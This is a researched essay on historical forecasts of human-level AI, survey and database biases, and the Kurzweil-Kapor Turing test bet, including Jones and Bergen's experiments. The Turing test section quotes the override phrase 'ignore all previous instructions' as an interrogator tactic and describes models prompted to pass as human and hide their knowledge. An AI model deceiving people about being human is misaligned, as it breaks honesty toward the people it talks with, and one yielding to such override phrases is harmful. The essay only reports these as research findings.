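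Expertise alone does not explain the later dates. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Katja Grace guessed that many respondents to the Bainbridge, Klein and AI@50 surveys were not AI experts. Those surveys produced some of the latest dates and one of the earlier ones. Attitudes to AGI seem to have influenced the forecasts more than technical training did.

The choice of event also mattered, and the AGI-09 survey is the best measure of how much, because the same people dated several events. Their median dates spanned 15 years, from 2030 for a child's school work to 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Their date for the Turing test, 2040, was 45 years earlier than Bainbridge's 2085. The difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so the difference in people must have contributed. Nobody can say exactly how much, since no two groups answered the same question.

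Bainbridge and Klein each also asked when something would happen without saying how sure respondents should be. In the Oxford survey, the median dates for a 50% and a 90% chance were a hundred years apart. If many of Bainbridge's 26 respondents gave dates they felt fairly sure of, their dates for a 50% chance could have been much earlier than 2085.

The option to answer "never" affected the results most at AI@50. At Oxford, only two of the 35 respondents thought human-level AI impossible, and three more implied that its eventual probability was between 50% and 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom left these answers out of the reported dates, but including so few would have moved the median by only one or two places in the ordered list of answers.

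Many of the AGI researchers may have said that superhuman intelligence would never arrive. Another blog post, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), counted nine such answers among the 21 on the AGI-09 chart, and 15 people who expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. If the count is right, a large part of the most optimistic group rejected the kind of event that Vinge had predicted would happen by 2030.

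### How much support there was for 2030

Goertzel and colleagues concluded that their results broadly agreed with those of Klein and AI@50. They wrote that in all three, significant numbers of informed people thought AGI likely around the middle of the century, and plausibly sooner. This describes their own respondents and Klein's fairly well, but not those at AI@50, where only 23 of 123 voters (19%) expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence within fifty years.

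The groups that gave probabilities treated 2030 as a real possibility. The typical Oxford respondent put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 10%. The typical AGI-09 respondent put the chance of a machine passing the Turing test at 10% by 2020 and 50% by 2040, so the figure for 2030 would be somewhere in between. These answers are compatible with Bostrom's view that superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not. They do not support Kurzweil's confidence in 2029, but they do not rule that date out.

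The similarity of the groups' dates is weaker evidence for those dates than it seems. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* interprets it mostly as evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. Anyone at an AGI conference in 2009 had almost certainly heard of Kurzweil's.

Readers in a forum discussion, *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, raised a more basic objection. One compared the poll to asking the Montgolfier brothers, who built the first balloon to carry people, when someone would land on the Moon. The reader argued that AI experts knew what others had already tried but not what human-level AI would require, and that they had no measured trend like Moore's law to extend. This was true in 2011, and it applied as much to the voters at AI@50 who said "never" as to the AGI researchers who expected success in the 2020s.

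## Were the predictions always about twenty years ahead?

People in AI have long joked that human-level machines are always about twenty years away. The famous forecasts of the 2000s roughly fit that pattern. Kurzweil's 2005 book, for example, gave a date of 2029, 24 years later. Armstrong and Sotala point out that such a date suits the forecaster because it is near enough to make his work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove him wrong during his career. If most forecasters chose their dates this way, the rough agreement on 2030 would be very weak evidence of when such machines will arrive.

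The largest collection of old forecasts only partly supports the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. About a third of the predicted dates were 16 to 25 years ahead, and in a later, cleaned version of the collection the median was 30 years. The collection's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, came from a misread spreadsheet.

### Turning 95 forecasts into 95 years

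Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the forecasts for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. They found 257 predictions, in a very broad sense. Armstrong (2012) writes in *AI timeline predictions* that even the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies counted as one. Only 95 of the predictions contained anything like a date for human-level AI.

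Few of the 95 predictions gave a year by which the chance would be 50%, so Armstrong read extracts and assigned a single year to each. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If the source was a survey, he took the median expert's answer. Some forecasters gave dates only for a less capable machine or for a superintelligence, and he used those dates unchanged. Under these rules, Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, which is 24 years after he wrote, the same wait as Kurzweil's. Vinge had said only that he would be surprised if it happened outside that window.

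Vague wording also made some predictions hard to date. "Within forty years" might mean a deadline forty years away or a range with its midpoint at twenty, so Armstrong had to decide case by case. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he invited readers to work out their own dates and released a copy of the data with his removed. He also disclosed that the data included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

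The 2012 paper labelled 62 of the predictions "expert" and 33 "non-expert". Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, so nearly two-thirds of all the dates fell outside that range. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years, and twelve predictions were for more than 75 years ahead.

Even the third of predictions that fell inside the range is weaker evidence than it looks, because Armstrong chose the range after seeing where the dates clustered. He started from a stereotype of 20 to 30 years, found that the dates did not quite fit it, and remarked that 15 to 25 would fit better. Waiting times have to cluster somewhere, so a cluster is stronger evidence when someone predicted its location beforehand.

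### The experts who weren't in the data

Armstrong and Sotala took the similarity between the two groups as a sign that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had not compared experts with non-experts. Their public spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a date, for example by extending a trend or making a philosophical argument, but not who was an expert. One of the eight options was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own judgement without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. That option applied to 62 predictions, the same as the paper's number of "experts".

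An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore be classed as a non-expert, as happened to Ben Goertzel, who helped run the AGI-09 survey. Journalists who quoted researchers were classed as experts, including Brad Darrach, who wrote the unreliable *Life* article of 1970. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others appeared in both groups because they had explained their dates on one occasion and not on another.

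Grace thought the labels had some meaning. People who appeared twice made up only a little over 10% of the data, and she saw about ten obviously dubious entries. But the labels matched real expertise too loosely to show whether experts and non-experts differ. The data do suggest that people give similar dates whether or not they offer reasons, which isn't surprising, since some people are in both groups.

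Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title as Grace's, and attributed the error to a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data. He argued that three other reasons still supported the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive: the experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists had found that people develop good judgement only under certain conditions. One of the most important conditions is quick feedback, which a chess player gets within hours but someone predicting human-level AI for 2040 may never get.

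These are good reasons to distrust any single forecaster, but weaker reasons to distrust the forecasts taken together. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) quotes Grace's view that when predicted dates are spread over a century, many of them must be wrong, but their overall distribution could still be informative.

### Who expected AI in 10 to 25 years

After Grace found the error, Armstrong counted the predictions again by the forecaster's field, using a version of the data that AI Impacts had cleaned. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the changes. Grace's group removed survey results, duplicates, predictions that were not really about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. They also added some that the original search had missed, for a total of 65.

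From the wording of each prediction, AI Impacts also inferred the first year in which human-level AI would be more likely than not. The table shows Armstrong's percentages beside the medians of those years for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Predictions since 2000 | Median since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 | 2033 |
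| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 41 | 2042 |

Dates near 2030 were typical of futurists and AGI researchers, while the median date from other AI researchers was almost two decades later. In surveys of the period, AGI researchers were also among the most optimistic. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but he called the data "incredibly sparse".

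The percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 54% for AGI researchers is probably seven out of thirteen. If two of those seven had given later dates, the figure would have been 38%. The medians for futurists and others each depend on six predictions, and AI Impacts does not always report them consistently. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives 2031 for futurists, and the dataset page gives 2062 for "others" in one place and 2101 in another.

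The range is also wider in the recount, where 36% of all predictions fall within a span of about fifteen years, compared with ten years in the 2012 paper. The comparison is rough because the two counts interpret the forecasts differently, but the cleaned data don't support the twenty-year joke any more strongly than the original data did.

AGI researchers and other AI researchers disagreed mostly about how late AI might come. The dates from the two groups' most optimistic members were only about five years apart, but those from their least optimistic members were at least sixty years apart.

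The forecasters were also less varied than 65 predictions might suggest. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from three groups of people. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, and 18 were by a close group of futurists who had come together in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists about the singularity and related ideas. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, held in 2011 and 2012. Most of these interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by the institute that had paid for the search. Muehlhauser suspected that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a rather different set of forecasts.

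### Did the wait stay the same as the years passed?

The joke is that forecasters keep picking a date twenty years away, however much time has passed. Testing this requires comparing forecasts from different decades, since a forecaster can have good reasons to pick such a date once.

Armstrong and Sotala tried to do this with the 15 forecasts in their data whose dates had passed. The waiting times in these failed forecasts looked much like those in the whole set, so they thought recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the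 thirty-year ones. Failed forecasts tend to be shorter because long ones take longer to fail. If the failures resemble the whole set, the later forecasters must have behaved differently from the earlier ones.

AI Impacts compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that they predicted similar waits, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the wait it predicted was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This appears to support the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, but most of the forecasts were made within a period of about twenty years, which is too short to show a long-run pattern.

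The older evidence is mixed. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. But the median answer in the 1972 poll of computer scientists was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that more people answered that poll than made all the predictions in the database up to 2005. She concluded that researchers had not simply said "twenty years" every year since the field began.

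The way people expressed doubt may also have made the early years look more hopeful than they were. Armstrong found no prediction from before the 1990s that put human-level AI more than fifty years away. He explained that early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, which gives no date to chart, while later ones were more willing to say it would take a century or two.

Muehlhauser proposed a weaker version of the joke, that people with no clear idea of when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years. Shorter estimates seem unreasonable without a known path to the technology, and longer ones seem overconfident without a specific obstacle. Judging by eye from a chart of forecasts and surveys, he thought the median predicted date had moved about one year later for every year that passed.

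Forecasters can reasonably predict the same wait year after year, even though it makes them look bad. Suppose someone believes that each year brings a 2.3% chance of the decisive discovery, whatever happened the year before. Until the discovery is made, the date by which she thinks it has a 50% chance of happening will always be about 30 years away. She doesn't shorten the wait because, on her view, a year without the discovery is little evidence about when it will come. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable probability distributions over future dates look the same after time has passed.

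The joke fits Kurzweil and Vinge poorly. Kurzweil kept to 2029 as it approached, so his wait shrank from 24 years to five. Vinge still thought his window reasonable in 2003, ten years after he first gave it. Both had committed to calendar dates that could pass within their lifetimes. The joke fits Moravec better. In the 1970s he said ten years and then twenty. In 2009, as Muehlhauser notes, he estimated that a $1,000 computer with the power of a brain was still 20 to 30 years away, though by then he had in mind a far cheaper machine than before.

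### Did they expect AI just before their own deaths?

Forecasters may also have picked dates they hoped to live to see. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she looked up people who had publicly predicted this technology and compared their dates with the years they would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched for each of them. Maes did not keep the data, so nobody can check his account.

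In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, turned the observation into a law: most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope in forecasts of other technologies. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that half of the forecasters expected it before they died, assuming they lived to 100.

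Kelly took this as support, but his law says that most predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime, and only half did, even assuming a generous lifespan of 100 years. His law is also much weaker than the pattern Maes described. A thirty-year-old who predicts AI in five years satisfies Kelly's law, though the date has nothing to do with when she will die.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter claim that the dates cluster around the end of the forecaster's life. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years either side of the expected death. That is at most a slight excess, since about 17% would have fallen that close if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death.

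AI Impacts instead tested whether older forecasters expected AI sooner, as they should if people place it near the end of their own lives. In the cleaned data, the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was -0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI. It might still hold for mind copying or the singularity, since people who hope to avoid death expect those events to save them. Maes could therefore have been right about the people in her talk.

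Of the forecasters of 2030, Kurzweil is the easiest to suspect of choosing a date he hoped to live to see. He was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029, and in 2004 he co-wrote a health book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86 in 2030. But anyone born in the 1940s who predicted 2030, for whatever reason, would have been in their eighties by then, and Bostrom will be only 60 in 2033. Kurzweil also published the hardware trend behind his date, and readers can check that trend without knowing his motives.

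### Why early dates are easier to find

A better-supported objection is that the public forecasts over-represent people who expected AI soon. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People tend to publish opinions that will surprise their readers, and a machine that might matter within ten years is more urgent than one that might matter in a hundred. Some of the bias also comes from the choice of subject. If ten authors each expect AI in a different decade of the century and each write a book about life in 2050, those who expect it before 2050 will describe it. The others will probably leave it out, so someone who later searches the books for predictions will find only the early dates.

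The people who compiled the original database sometimes made this worse. They recorded Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction, but left out the view of Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him. In another case, members of a group had apparently chosen between AI within 70 years, much later, or never, and the database included only the "within 70 years" answers. AI Impacts tried to correct such entries in its own version.

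Comparing public statements with surveys gives an estimate of the bias, because surveys also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts found that survey medians were roughly a decade later than the medians of public statements by similar people, with differences ranging from zero to about two decades. Adding roughly a decade to the overall median for public statements since 2000 would move it from 2042 to the early 2050s.

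The estimate rests on only seven rough comparisons. The survey gave a later date than the statements in three of them, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and a date two years earlier in one. In the other three, the survey date fell within the range of the statements. The 23-year difference is between Bainbridge's 2085 and the statements of "others", for which AI Impacts used 2062. With its other figure for that group, 2101, the survey would have been 16 years earlier. The bias very likely exists, because there are strong reasons to expect it, but "a decade" is little more than a guess at its size.

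Public forecasts may also lean early because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and AGI researchers in particular. These two groups made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000, which is out of proportion to their numbers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of about two decades between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers as an upper bound on this effect between the two groups. The effect could be much smaller, since some of the gap may reflect what AGI researchers knew.

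### Were the early forecasts as bad as their reputation?

Many people dismissed the forecasts of the 2000s because earlier ones had failed so badly. For a 2016 study, Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and traced many of the famous quotations to their sources. He found that the early optimism was real, and strongest between 1956 and 1973, but later writers had often exaggerated it.

Some of the first researchers were optimistic because they believed that great chess playing contained the essence of human thought, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to human intelligence. Others expected to find out fairly quickly how people think. Both beliefs were wrong, but that doesn't discredit forecasts based on something else, such as the price of computing.

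Muehlhauser also found prominent people who did not share the optimism. In a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described the limits of current programs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told him his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky added that he would bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce was unmoved and asked whether he would live to see it.

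Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single part had an easily described job. This is a fair description of the artificial neural networks that later succeeded at both tasks. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

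Many other early researchers may have shared Shannon and Pierce's doubts without publishing them. The vast majority of early AI publications gave no indication of how fast their authors expected the field to move, and Muehlhauser thought doubters might have had less reason than optimists to bring it up. If so, the reputation of the early forecasts has the same bias towards early dates as the database.

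In 1977 even McCarthy gave only a vague forecast, saying that human-level AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years". In 1984, near the height of the boom in expert systems, senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues against inflated expectations. There they introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse in support that they feared would follow.

Muehlhauser also wondered whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He guessed that he might well have if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, particularly from 1965 onwards, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that Muehlhauser found largely correct. He admitted he could not be sure, because he already knew how the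 next fifty years had gone.

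## Has a machine passed the Turing test that Kurzweil set for 2029?

No machine has passed Kurzweil's test yet, and he has until the end of 2029. Language models have passed five-minute and fifteen-minute Turing tests judged by members of the public. The test Kurzweil agreed to in 2002 is harder, because each of three selected judges can question the machine for two hours.

### The bet

Kurzweil made the bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it will go to the Kurzweil Foundation.

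Both men gave their reasons in *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a school exam or winning *Jeopardy!*, because these depend on recalling facts. But a judge in a Turing test can ask about anything, including how things smell and what it is like to feel ashamed. People know such things from having bodies and living among others, and Kapor thought most of this knowledge was tacit, meaning nobody had written it down. He concluded that a computer could never learn it from scanned books, and so "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it".

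Kapor also doubted that engineers could get round this by copying the brain. Hormones regulate emotion and emotion regulates thought, but scientists knew almost nothing about how the brain and the hormone system work together. Describing the brain as a computer might prove no better than the old comparison with a telephone switchboard.

Kurzweil's argument relied on faster computers and brain scanning, as it later did in his book. He added that a machine built on the brain's principles would need an education, which it could get quickly by reading all human literature and millions of websites.

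Kurzweil agreed with Kapor that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but he saw it as one more ability of the brain that engineers could reproduce. He also believed that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test, so a machine that passed would need to have human-level intelligence.

### What the machine has to do

Turing had left out most of the details, so Kurzweil drew up a procedure in consultation with Kapor. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives these steps:

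1. Kurzweil and Kapor each join a committee, or send someone in their place, and together choose a third member who holds a middle position.
2. The committee picks three judges, and three people to compete with the computer. The judges must not know these people, even by reputation.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message, for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
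4. Each judge decides whether each of the four is a human or a machine, and ranks them from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if at least two judges thought it was human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

Nobody has to tell the truth in the interviews, so both the computer and the people can make up a life story. The judges and the human competitors must not have had their intelligence enhanced by machines, even by an external computer, so a judge presumably couldn't ask another AI system for help.

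The committee has to hold at least three such trials in a session, but Kurzweil and Kapor didn't specify how many the computer must pass, which could decide the bet. Suppose a machine imitates people perfectly, so that the judges can only rank the four candidates at random and call the one they rank lowest the machine. At least two of the three judges will then take the computer for a human 84% of the time. It will meet the ranking condition only 56% of the time, because the people are as likely as the computer to come out near the top. Whenever it meets the ranking condition in this case, it also has the votes it needs, so 56% is also its chance of passing a trial.

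Over three trials, this perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. If the committee required it to pass all three, Kurzweil would probably lose a session even with this machine.

Kurzweil doesn't have to wait for the final session in 2029. He or another committee member can call one earlier by paying for it, though the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before the final one. He wins the bet if a machine passes in any session. The two men can also agree to change the rules if these prove unfair, unworkable, inconsistent or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. When Kurzweil reposted the rules in 2020, as *A wager on the Turing test*, they were the same as in 2002.

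### From Eugene Goostman to GPT-4

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. It convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. That was roughly what Turing had predicted for 2000, but as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, his prediction was not the pass mark for the test.

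Kurzweil was unimpressed and published a transcript to show the program's weaknesses. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims like this one. Long Now asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and Kapor replied, "Not at all".

Large language models did better. In 2023 the company AI21 Labs ran an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. *Who are you?* reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% when the partner was a bot. However, two minutes is a short time, and people playing for fun may not try hard.

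Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, have run the most informative series of tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a public online test in which the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games and real people did so in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time.

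Jones and Bergen called the 2024 result a pass because interrogators did no better than chance at identifying GPT-4 as a machine. This seems generous, because interrogators judged real people to be human noticeably more often than they did GPT-4. They must have noticed some difference between the two.

### A direct choice between person and machine

Jones and Bergen then used a stricter design that is closer to Turing's. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to choose which one is human, so an interrogator inclined to believe everyone can no longer accept both. In earlier experiments of this kind, interrogators identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

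The new results first appeared in 2025, and a journal published them with a longer follow-up in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The participants were 126 undergraduates at the university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human whom the interrogator had to identify. The interrogator saw the two conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes before giving a verdict. A typical game contained only eight messages.

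The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. The three language models received a basic prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human, along with a description of the game and some recent news. In other rounds, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a longer "persona" prompt, which added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

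The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. A score of 50% is what they would produce by guessing.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

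People chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person almost three times out of four, well above the half expected from guessing. Turing's forecast for 2000, that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, had clearly come true by 2025. LLaMa's result is less certain. The undergraduates chose it in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 36% to 55%, so they may have had some ability to recognise it.

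A machine could appear more human than a human because interrogators compared both with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and the machine had instructions for fitting that idea. Jones and Bergen suggest that the people might have done equally well if someone had also told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

The questions people asked count against Kapor's argument. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective approaches, probably because the models had learned from a huge amount of writing about them. Much of the knowledge that Kapor thought nobody had written down was apparently in that text, at least in enough detail for a few minutes' chat. Kurzweil was right that a machine could learn this by reading, though the models did so without the brain research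 he thought they would need first.

Five minutes might still have been too short for interrogators to identify the machines, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific and fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%. They chose ELIZA in 17%.

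The longer test shows that the machines' success did not depend on a five-minute limit. Among people from Prolific, however, LLaMa scored nine points lower than in the five-minute games, and ELIZA about ten points lower. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the extra time helped the interrogators somewhat. Nobody knows how much further the scores would fall over two hours.

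### How far these tests fall short of the bet

The table compares the fifteen-minute experiment with the rules of the bet.

| Condition | The bet | Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute test |
|---|---|---|
| Form of conversation | Text messages | Text messages |
| Made-up life stories | Allowed | Allowed |
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 15 minutes, divided between two candidates |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Members of the public, recruited online |
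| Human competitors | Three, chosen by the committee | One at a time, from the same group as the judges |
| Pass mark | Two of three judges' votes, plus the ranking | Interrogators do no better than chance |
| Repetition | At least three trials | 150 games for GPT-5 and 151 for LLaMa |

The experiment matches the bet only in the form of conversation and the freedom to invent a life story. Its 150 games give a more reliable result than the nine verdicts a computer would receive in three trials of the bet. But it did not meet the bet's conditions on the length of the interviews, the choice of judges and competitors, and the ranking against three people, and these conditions should make the bet harder for a machine.

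An interrogator who divides fifteen minutes between two conversations can give each about seven and a half minutes of attention. The bet allows sixteen times as much, and the machine would have to keep its invented life consistent throughout. Kurzweil pointed out in 2002 that most people can't make up a fully convincing life story, while the human competitors can use their own.

The judges may matter even more. Kapor or his representative will help choose them, and will presumably want people who know how language models go wrong. In the five-minute games, interrogators identified the human most often when they typed something bizarre or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a model drop its role. Few people thought of doing this, but an expert judge could spend two hours on it.

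The evidence that experts would do better is mixed. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting the models. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made people more accurate. But these participants rated their own knowledge, and probably very few studied AI for a living. Jones and Bergen say future work could test expert judges, rewards for accuracy, or conversations of an hour or more. Even their longest test was much shorter than the one-hour version that respondents to the AGI-09 survey were asked to imagine.

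### Could an intelligent machine fail?

AI companies generally train their systems to be truthful and to admit that they are machines. A system that always admitted this would fail the test as soon as a judge asked whether it was human, however intelligent it was. Kapor would then win the bet even if the system had every ability he thought machines could not have.

The experiments suggest that this problem is easy to avoid. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 pretended convincingly to be people when given a suitable prompt. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). Newer systems might refuse to impersonate people, but the rules allow Kurzweil to supply the computer, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain a freely available model like LLaMa to do so.

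*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, notes that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. An AI company also gains little from a product that can pass as human for two hours, so Kurzweil may still need to find someone willing to build one for the test.

A machine might also give itself away by being too capable. Some of the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's experiments came from interrogators who chose the human because that person didn't know something, so a machine has to hide much of its knowledge. This is partly an unfair handicap, but it also tests whether the machine can work out how an ordinary person would behave, which is a real social skill. The basic prompt gave the models the goal of seeming human, and they still did badly. Bergen told Dolan that they could appear human but were less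 able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". A machine that needs someone else to work this out is missing part of human intelligence.

A commenter in *AGI When?*, a discussion on the prediction site Manifold, argues that the bet deliberately demands more than intelligence so that a pass would be beyond doubt. This fits Kapor's essay, which is about how hard it is to impersonate a person. If judges in 2029 identified a machine only because it showed too much knowledge, Kurzweil could argue that the rules had become unfair, but he would need Kapor's agreement to change them. Otherwise he would lose the bet, and his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test would have failed on the terms he had accepted. His broader claim about human-level intelligence would have to be judged separately.

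Kurzweil believed that only a machine with fully human intelligence could pass a properly designed test. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) distinguishes three views of language models. Some people take their success as a sign of intelligence, some accept that they have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that any model has passed. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test while lacking many human abilities, so passing a test that short doesn't show that a machine has fully human intelligence. A two-hour test by determined experts would give much better evidence, because they could ask the machine to learn a new game, follow a long argument or explain a joke it had never seen. They still couldn't test abilities that require a body.

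### The state of the bet

The bet's page still showed no winner in April 2026. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that Kurzweil still expected a machine to pass by 2029 and thought that date might be conservative.

Forecasters favour Kurzweil, but they disagree about how likely he is to win. On 30 October 2025, the 525 people who had answered Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave him an 85% chance. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. That question depends on Long Now announcing a winner, so its odds also reflect the risk of a dispute or of a session that never takes place. This can't explain the whole difference,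 because in November 2025 a page of Manifold questions, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*, listed one with the same wording as Barnett's at only 55%.

Another Metaculus question also makes 85% look high. In October 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, and forecasters gave a 75% chance that it would happen by October 2033. Their probability for the end of 2029 was therefore between 50% and 75%. The bet will be roughly a long test with well-informed judges if Kapor gets the judges he wants. In February 2025 the median had been 4 December 2028, so it moved five months later over the period when the GPT-4.5 results appeared. Forecasters evidently didn't think that success in five-minute chats had brought success in the long test any closer. All these figures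 predate the publication of the fifteen-minute results.

Kurzweil's chances also depend on how the committee counts the trials. A perfect imitator with three sessions to try would win him the bet about 93% of the time if it had to pass two of the three trials in a session, and about 44% of the time if it had to pass all three.

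## How much else of what was forecast exists in 2026?

Kurzweil and Moravec both predicted steps towards human-level AI, and many of their dates have passed. When volunteers checked Kurzweil's predictions, 42% of their ratings were favourable for the 2009 predictions and 24% for the 2019 ones. Moravec expected an all-purpose household robot by 2010, but no company clearly sells one in 2026. But AI systems could do a child's school work years before the typical AGI researcher in 2009 expected, and they now solve mathematical problems that very few people can solve.

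### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) divided his account of 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer took the statements in random order and rated at least ten, and one rated all 172. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, since Kurzweil had evidently picked 2009 because it was ten years ahead.

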